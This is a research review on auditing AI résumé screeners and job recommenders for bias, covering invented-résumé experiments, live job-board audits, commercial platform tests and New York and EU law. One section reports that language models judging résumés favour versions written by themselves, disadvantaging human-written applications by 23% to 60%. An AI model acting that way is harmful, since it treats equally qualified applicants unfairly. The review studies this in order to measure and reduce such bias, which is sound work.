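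### Job lists with different personal details

*Before a Human Reads the Name* comes closest to testing an actual recommender. It used twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying names, pronouns, memberships and descriptive words such as "decisive" or "empathetic". Five models then recommended ten job titles for each version, without a list of vacancies to choose from.

For GPT-4o-mini, the top five jobs for the male and female versions of a résumé had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.37, which means they shared fewer than three jobs on average. In a smaller check with eight other résumés, the overlap was 0.52 between repeats of the same prompt and 0.53 between male and female versions. The personal details therefore changed the lists no more than repeating the prompt did, so the low overlap in the first test may not be a sign of steering. With one model and eight résumés, this is only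 weak evidence that the details have no effect.

Overlap can also miss a small shift in one direction. The top-ranked job was in management 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for male versions. This gap was in the same direction for all five models, whether the prompt described a regular recruiter or a senior expert. The gap may come from the added wording, since some male versions included phrases such as "board committee chair", which a model could reasonably treat as experience.

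The same wording had a clearer effect on pay estimates. In a separate test, four models estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.9% higher for descriptions typical of men than for those typical of women, even when the name and pronouns stayed the same. A recommender that includes expected pay could show two equally qualified nurses different salaries for similar jobs.

### Estimating the weight of a detail

The freelancer experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues offers a way to measure how much a hobby counts compared with real qualifications. Because Gemini scored every combination of attributes, the weight of any one of them is simply a difference between averages:

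weight = average score with the attribute − average score without it

Having a bachelor's degree instead of a master's lowered a developer's score by 0.06 points, while too little experience lowered it by 2.25. A female or Arabic-sounding name changed the average score by no more than 0.002, which chance could explain, so Gemini was evidently able to give almost no weight to a detail that shouldn't matter.

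Here too, though, opposite effects can cancel out. Developers with Arabic-sounding names scored 0.026 points lower than those with European male names when everything else matched the project perfectly, but Gemini penalised them 0.071 points less when they lacked experience. A hobby could likewise help weak candidates slightly and hurt strong ones. Gemini also relied more on personal characteristics when it compared profiles side by side, so a weight measured from individual scores may not apply to a system that ranks candidates.

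Hobbies weren't among the profiles' attributes. Adding them with three values (none, chess and rowing) would triple the number of profiles from 10,800 to 32,400. Scoring that many with a language model is affordable, and the results should be precise because fewer than 3% of Gemini's scores changed when the researchers repeated the request.

### Plain and polished writing

Writing style is irrelevant to most jobs, but it is part of every section of a résumé, so a tester can't delete it like a list of hobbies. *Building Job Seekers' Profiles*, by Lavado and Zejnilovic, tested its effect on a live system at Job Market Finland, the country's public employment service. Job seekers describe their work, and the system suggests seven occupations and 20 skills to add to their profiles. The service then uses these labels to match job seekers with vacancies.

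The researchers took official ESCO descriptions of 63 occupations, removed the job titles and put the text in the first person. They used ChatGPT to write a simpler and a more complex version of each, then asked Gemini to improve the simpler one, as a job seeker might. The table shows the average position of the right occupation among the suggestions, so lower numbers are better. If the right occupation was missing, they counted it as eighth.

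| Description | Average position | Correct skills suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Original ESCO text | 1.79 | 5.84 |
| Complex | 2.70 | 5.67 |
| Simple | 3.49 | 5.02 |
| Simple, then improved by Gemini | 4.52 | 4.92 |

Complex wording worked better than simple wording, although both described the same work. The differences in skills were small enough to be due to chance. The original probably did best because both it and the system's labels come from the ESCO database. Gemini's version was the longest, but it did no better than the plain text it was supposed to improve. It was also the furthest from the original meaning, perhaps because Gemini replaced specific duties with general praise.

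The system uses word2vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, so a current language model may work better on plain writing. If it doesn't, differences in writing style could look like occupational bias. An electrician who writes "I put in wiring and fix faults" might get worse suggestions than a data analyst who writes in the language of job advertisements, even if the recommender treats the two occupations equally.

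### Applications written by AI

Many applicants now have a model write their résumés, and the choice of model can matter. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang took 2,245 résumés written by people and had several models write alternative versions. When the same models judged the résumés, most preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The rate of self-preference ranged from 67% to 82% for the major models.

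In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own. The disadvantage for human writers was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smaller in agriculture, the arts and car-related work. Few other results compare the effect of an irrelevant feature across fields. Telling the models to ignore who wrote the text, or combining their votes with those of smaller models, reduced the models' preference for their own writing by 17% to 63%.

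Models also differ in how they rate each other's writing. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine models score them from 1 to 10. When the evaluators didn't see the CV, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and letters by Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 below it. When they did see it, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points, as facts about the candidate mostly displaced the effect of style.

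The remaining effect could still decide who made a shortlist. In the worst combination, stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B and weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places because of the choice of model, in addition to the two or so who would have lost them anyway through ordinary variation in the scores. Similarity to the job advertisement was the most rewarded feature of a letter. Keyword stuffing exploits a stronger form of the same effect.

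A recommender's general preference for a candidate's writing style wouldn't change the order of her jobs. The preference could matter more for job advertisements, which employers also use AI to write. A recommender might rank a vacancy higher because a familiar model wrote the advertisement, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Support for a political party

*Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Veldanda, Grob and colleagues, 2023) is the only direct test found of party support on résumés. The team added a sentence about volunteering for the Democratic or Republican Party to 334 real résumés from information technology, teaching and construction, then asked three models whether each résumé suited a job category. This is closer to what a job recommender does than choosing between two applicants is.

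The study measured how often each model correctly accepted people from the category in question. Claude v1 accepted Democrats more often than Republicans. GPT-3.5 did so only for teaching, where the gap was 30 percentage points. Google's Bard had no significant gap. None of the three models showed a detectable racial or gender bias on the same résumés, so an audit that varied only names would have missed the political bias.

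The political gaps were no longer significant when the models first summarised the résumé and then judged the summary. GPT-3.5 usually left the party out of its summaries, but Claude kept it in roughly a fifth to a third of them. The models' judgments showed little bias even when the summaries still mentioned sensitive details such as party or pregnancy. Veldanda and colleagues suggest that models can attend to relevant information more easily in a shorter text.

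These models are long obsolete, and political bias may have changed direction between model generations, as racial bias did. Gao and colleagues also criticise the study for using real résumés that differ in quality. For the political comparison, this is a smaller problem than the models' age, because the researchers added the party sentences to the same set of résumés.

None of the 334 résumés belonged to a political staffer, for whom party is part of the job. A recommender can reasonably show a Republican aide vacancies in Republican offices, because Democratic offices are unlikely to hire her. But her party shouldn't affect the level of those jobs or which jobs outside politics she is shown. A tester can therefore change the party on a staffer's résumé and compare the two lists of recommendations after removing the partisan jobs.

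### Deleting the sections

The obvious remedy is to delete hobbies, memberships and similar sections before the model reads the résumé, which removes clues that remain when an employer hides names. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash's score for identifying ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13 when all the added lines were removed. Deletion also ends the advantage that Chen and Xiao found for simply having an extra section. It doesn't remove clues in the work history, such as a job at a women's charity.

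Deleting hobbies and similar sections mainly hurts people with little paid experience. A graduate who ran a campaign's phone bank as a volunteer may lose the strongest part of her résumé, while a nurse with eight years on a ward loses only a line about hiking. Languages often appear in the same section as hobbies, and deleting them would hurt a salesperson who speaks German and wants to work with German clients.

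Deleting irrelevant sections would also hurt career changers. Suppose a nurse who wants to leave nursing has kept a local charity's accounts for five years. If the software deletes her volunteering, only her nursing experience remains, and the recommender will probably suggest more nursing jobs.

A better rule is to sort lines by what they describe, whatever heading they appear under. It would move unpaid work with duties and dates into the experience section, and languages into skills. It would remove leisure interests and, for jobs outside politics, the names of political parties. But if a language model does the sorting, it could introduce its own bias, as the racial differences in Seshadri and colleagues' summaries suggest.

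Unlike a screener, a recommender can also run the résumé with and without the extra sections and show both sets of results, because showing one person more jobs doesn't take a place from anyone else. It can mark the jobs that appear only because of the job seeker's volunteering or hobbies. The charity's bookkeeper could then see the accounting jobs and decide for herself whether the experience is relevant.

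## Whether findings from invented résumés hold for systems in use

Most of the evidence so far comes from résumés that researchers wrote or altered and usually submitted to a language model outside any product. People who study hiring disagree about how much such tests reveal about the software that job boards and employers use.

Invented résumés are useful because they isolate a cause, as in any correspondence experiment. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, also point out that outsiders can run such tests, which matters because private companies own most of the world's largest job boards and rarely explain how their recommenders work.

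Critics object that invented résumés are too tidy. Castleman and colleagues' models did worse on real software résumés than on invented ones. The test candidates may also differ from the people these tools usually assess. According to *Key findings how are employers automating their recruitment processes*, by the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, employers mainly use these tools for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduates with little experience. A nurse with eight years on a ward is not an inexperienced graduate and, in most places, would not be competing with hundreds of applicants.

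A second criticism is that testing a model on its own is not the same as testing the product that uses it. PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement* describes hiring software in which a model extracts the skills from a job description and looks for evidence of them in the résumé. Recruiters can change how much each skill counts, and a fixed formula then calculates the score. A tester who asked the same model to rate the candidate out of 100 would be testing a step that the product doesn't contain.

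Submitting invented profiles to a live product addresses the second criticism but not the first. The economists Zhang and Kuhn did this on a large scale.

### An audit of four Chinese job boards

Zhang and Kuhn tested the recommenders of China's four largest job boards, which together have more than 100 million active job seekers a month. The experiment ran from July 2020 to April 2021:

1. On each board they chose 35 job types, such as data analyst in the software industry. Some were mostly female, some mixed and some mostly male, and they ranged from junior to senior.
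2. For each job type in each of four cities, they created two pairs of profiles, one with three years of experience and one with thirteen. The two profiles in a pair differed only in their declared gender and a name to match. This made 560 profiles per board and 2,240 in total.
3. They published both profiles in a pair at the same moment and immediately recorded up to 100 recommended jobs for each.
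4. Two weeks later they recorded each profile's top ten jobs, applied to all ten, refreshed the page and recorded the new top ten. They did this twice more at two-week intervals.

Each profile sent 30 applications and received six more lists after the first. The paper's introduction mentions six rounds of applications, but its detailed description of the design includes three.

On average, 87.6 of every 100 recommended jobs were the same for the man and the woman. The table compares the men's jobs with the women's, first for jobs that only one of the two received and then for all recommended jobs.

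| Men's jobs compared with women's | Jobs that only one received | All jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay | 1.5% higher | 0.2% higher |
| Experience requested | 7.2% more | 0.9% more |
| Stereotypically female wording | 0.58 standard deviations less | 0.07 standard deviations less |

To measure the wording, Zhang and Kuhn scored 172 common words and phrases using published lists, two surveys and ChatGPT. Advertisements that only women received were more likely to mention patience, carefulness, flexible schedules and facial appearance. Those that only men received were more likely to mention leadership, night work and working under pressure.

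The lists differed in 12.4% of their jobs, but gender may not account for all of that difference. Job boards often spread applicants across vacancies, so even two identical men might get slightly different lists. Zhang and Kuhn had no pairs of the same gender to check this. Random differences can't explain, however, why the jobs recommended to women consistently asked for less experience, so Zhang and Kuhn base their conclusions on the kinds of jobs in each list.

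### Separating the profile from users' behaviour

A live recommender can use a profile's contents, recruiters' responses to it and the job seeker's activity on the site. These become available one after another, so the timing of the experiment separates their effects.

When a profile has just gone online, the board has no clicks from its owner or views from recruiters to work with, so any systematic difference between the two lists must start from the declared gender or the name. Zhang and Kuhn found nearly the full effect at this point. Among jobs that only one of the pair received, the gap in stereotypically female wording was 95% as large as in the whole experiment. The gap in experience was just as large as later, while the gap in pay was about three-quarters as large and not statistically significant at this stage. The boards were evidently using gender directly to match profiles to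 jobs, which Chinese law allows.

Matching on content can still reflect other people's behaviour, because a job board might have trained its matching program on years of applications and clicks. The experiment can't distinguish such a program from one that simply compares texts.

For the next two weeks the profiles were inactive, but recruiters could find and open them. The share of jobs that differed within a pair rose from 9.7% to 12.2%, the largest jump between any two lists. Each recruiter view of a pair was associated with about one more differing job per thousand. Zhang and Kuhn treat this as suggestive evidence that the boards learn from recruiters. A shortage of workers in some job types could produce the same pattern, since it would bring more views and give the board more suitable vacancies to recommend. Their checks suggest that this doesn't explain all of the pattern.

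Once the profiles began applying, the share that differed kept rising and reached 17.6%. The gap in stereotypically female wording, measured over all jobs, grew from about 0.07 to more than 0.10 standard deviations, while the other gaps showed no clear trend. The boards may have learned from the applications, but recruiters were still responding to the profiles during those weeks, which may also have affected the recommendations. When Zhang and Kuhn compared only lists recorded seconds apart, before and after a set of applications, none of the gaps in job characteristics grew significantly. They had also concluded in the 2024 version of *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* that applications added essentially nothing to the gender gap, so the effect of applications is the least certain of their results.

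The test profiles always applied to the top ten recommended jobs, whatever they were. With a real woman, the job board might learn from her choices and stop suggesting stereotypical jobs if she ignored them, or suggest more if she applied for them.

### What the job-board audit leaves open

The study is strong evidence that invented profiles can reveal how a live recommender works. It is weaker evidence about today's products because it ended before ChatGPT was released. Job boards in countries that restrict the use of gender may also produce different results.

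It also can't show whether the boards gave too much weight to a candidate's current field. Every profile asked for a job in the occupation it already had, so a board would have recommended the same jobs whether it relied on the candidate's stated wish or her work history. A tester could distinguish the two by entering a different desired occupation. This tests the effect of a stated wish more cleanly than a chatbot allows, because the recommender doesn't have to extract the wish from a paragraph of text.

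In around 90% of cases, the recommended jobs required no more education or experience than the candidate had. But the jobs required 2.4 years of experience on average, and half of the profiles had thirteen years. The boards may have underrated experienced candidates, but this gap doesn't prove it, because employers usually state a minimum. It would be worth testing.

Fake profiles also cause problems on a live site. The design called for up to 67,200 applications, and recruiters occasionally contacted people who didn't exist. Some boards blocked accounts that looked suspicious, although this affected men's and women's profiles equally. A tester who recorded only the first list would avoid nearly all contact with recruiters and, on these boards, would still have found most of the bias.

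### Four million real applications

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied real applicants instead of invented ones. They obtained records of about 4 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The hiring-software company pymetrics had screened all the applications, and it gave up any right to edit or veto the research.

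Applicants in this study played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a program to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database, and then recommended applicants who played like the employees. Because these programs were not language models reading résumés, the study provides no direct evidence about how such a model treats a nurse's or an electrician's résumé. Résumé audits can still use the way Bommasani and colleagues analysed the results.

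American regulators compare how often a screening method selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

A ratio between two groups' recommendation rates below 0.8 is a warning sign if chance is an unlikely explanation. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, which is above 0.8.

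Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratio for each position separately. About 11% of positions failed for Black applicants and 5% for Asian applicants, after a correction for testing many positions at once. The failing positions were popular, receiving 26% of all applications from Black candidates and 15% of those from Asian candidates. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled the data and found no gap large enough to cause concern.

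Grouping the positions by occupation wasn't enough to reveal the problem. In computing and mathematical jobs, which include data analysis, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the limit, although 17% of the positions failed. In sales, the ratio was 0.94 and 3% of the positions failed. Healthcare, the skilled trades and politics don't appear as separate groups in the results.

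In the real hiring data that Bommasani and colleagues studied, about 60% of applicants didn't state their race, and the researchers had no independent measure of the applicants' ability. They can show that a position's screening favoured one group, but not whether the people it rejected would have done the job well. A tester who invents résumés knows which candidate is better qualified, but not how that candidate would fare in a real labour market.

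### Opposite errors in five fields

An audit across occupations can go wrong in the same way as the pooled analysis. In this invented example, a recommender's average level gap differs between the five fields:

| Field | Average level gap |
|---|---|
| Skilled trades | −0.4 |
| Healthcare | −0.2 |
| Data analysis | 0.0 |
| Sales | +0.3 |
| Politics | +0.3 |

The average over all five is exactly zero, although electricians are getting helpers' jobs and salespeople are getting jobs they can't do.

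A recommender can also err in opposite directions within a field, for example by placing ward nurses too low and nurse managers too high. An auditor should therefore publish results for each base résumé as well as for each field.

But smaller groups make the results less certain. In the earlier example audit, splitting a field's 20 résumés into four specialisms of five each would double the standard error of the own-field share from about 0.035 to 0.07. Bommasani and colleagues faced the same problem and left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. An auditor who wants to compare ward nurses with nurse managers needs to write more résumés of each kind.

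### When many employers use the same software

A test of one model also can't show what happens when many employers rely on it. Among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% received no recommendation for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. Bommasani and colleagues ran the same analysis on an earlier correspondence experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, which didn't share one screening system. The share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was about what independent decisions would produce.

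If several job boards used the same model and it never showed clinic management jobs to nurses, a nurse who tried another of those boards would miss the same jobs again. An auditor who tests only one board can't tell how easily its users could find the missing jobs elsewhere.

Bommasani and colleagues combined real candidates with some of the control of an experiment. They had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 of its models, including models for jobs the applicants had never sought. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. RecruitBench, by contrast, has real outcomes but seems to record only one job for most candidates. A job board that cooperated with researchers could test each real résumé against many jobs, and add variants of it to find out what caused a result. Without such access, outsiders have to rely on test accounts.

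### The same CV with different scores

*Humanless Resources*, a report by the British campaign group Privacy International, describes tests of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. The group used test accounts on free trials for employers. Two staff members supplied real information about their own careers, one for a legal officer's job and one for a technologist's.

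Privacy International posted ten identical advertisements for each job and submitted the same CV once to each (*Technical Annex*, 2026). It then submitted the CV ten times to a single advertisement. Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores. In a later test on Talenteria, the group set the software to reject candidates who scored below 6 out of 10, interview those between 6 and 9, and make offers to those above 9. Scores on Talenteria varied enough that the same person could get either an interview or a rejection.

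Both platforms also preferred CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job description, even though these CVs left out the names of the candidate's employers and university. This result, from commercial products, agrees with the studies in which models rewarded similarity to the advertisement.

The tests covered only two people and two jobs, so they can't show that the platforms treat some occupations worse than others. They do show that results vary between repeat runs on these platforms, not only in chatbots. Someone who submitted a legal officer's CV and a technologist's CV only once each could have mistaken this variation for occupational bias.

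In its reply, Talenteria (2026) accepted that scores may vary somewhat and said that recruiters, not the software, should make the decisions. It also said that the trial used OpenAI models from the GPT-4 generation, which it has since replaced with GPT-5 models. The old version scored broad categories such as skills and education, and the new one extracts specific requirements from each job description. Some customers can also choose their own OpenAI model.

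This reply weakens the test as evidence about the current product, but it also creates a problem for every other audit. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, so a careful study could be out of date before it is published, and two employers with the same software may be running different models. An audit report should give the date, version and settings, and someone needs to repeat at least a small part of the audit after each major update.

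### What the law requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, normally from records of real candidates. If there are too few records, the auditor may use test data, which could include invented résumés.

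The law doesn't require a test of occupational bias, because occupation isn't one of the characteristics it covers. It doesn't require a test of the software's competence either, so software that picked applicants at random would pass easily, because it would select every group at about the same rate.

Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance lets a vendor combine data from several employers and seems to merge all their positions in its example calculation. Similar pooling hid the disparities at pymetrics. Enforcement is also weak, because employers can largely decide for themselves that the law doesn't apply to them. The law probably doesn't cover most job recommenders, because the rules define a candidate as someone who has already applied for a specific position.

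The European Union's AI Act is broader and classes AI systems for recruitment as high-risk, including those meant to place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. The main duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Council gave its final approval on 29 June. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the new date is 2 December 2027, and the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight stay the same. A separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system has applied since August 2026.

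The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the delay gives the EU more time but solves little. For job seekers, the delay means that the Act's main protections against bad hiring software won't apply for another year.

When they do, the Act will come closer than New York's law to requiring a test of competence. Providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state it in the instructions and test the system against measures chosen in advance. But the Act doesn't define accuracy for a list of recommended jobs. A provider could measure it by how well the list predicts people's next jobs, and a recommender that showed nurses only nursing jobs might score well.

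Providers must also check their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Underrating electricians isn't illegal discrimination in itself, so the Act doesn't clearly require anyone to check for it. It could still matter legally if the error mostly affected one sex, as it might in a trade where nearly all workers are men.

A job board's recommender may well count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, which lists systems used to target job advertisements. A general chatbot is harder to classify, because the category depends on what the provider intends the system to do. Someone who asks a chatbot for jobs that fit her résumé may therefore have less protection than someone who gets the same recommendations from a job board.
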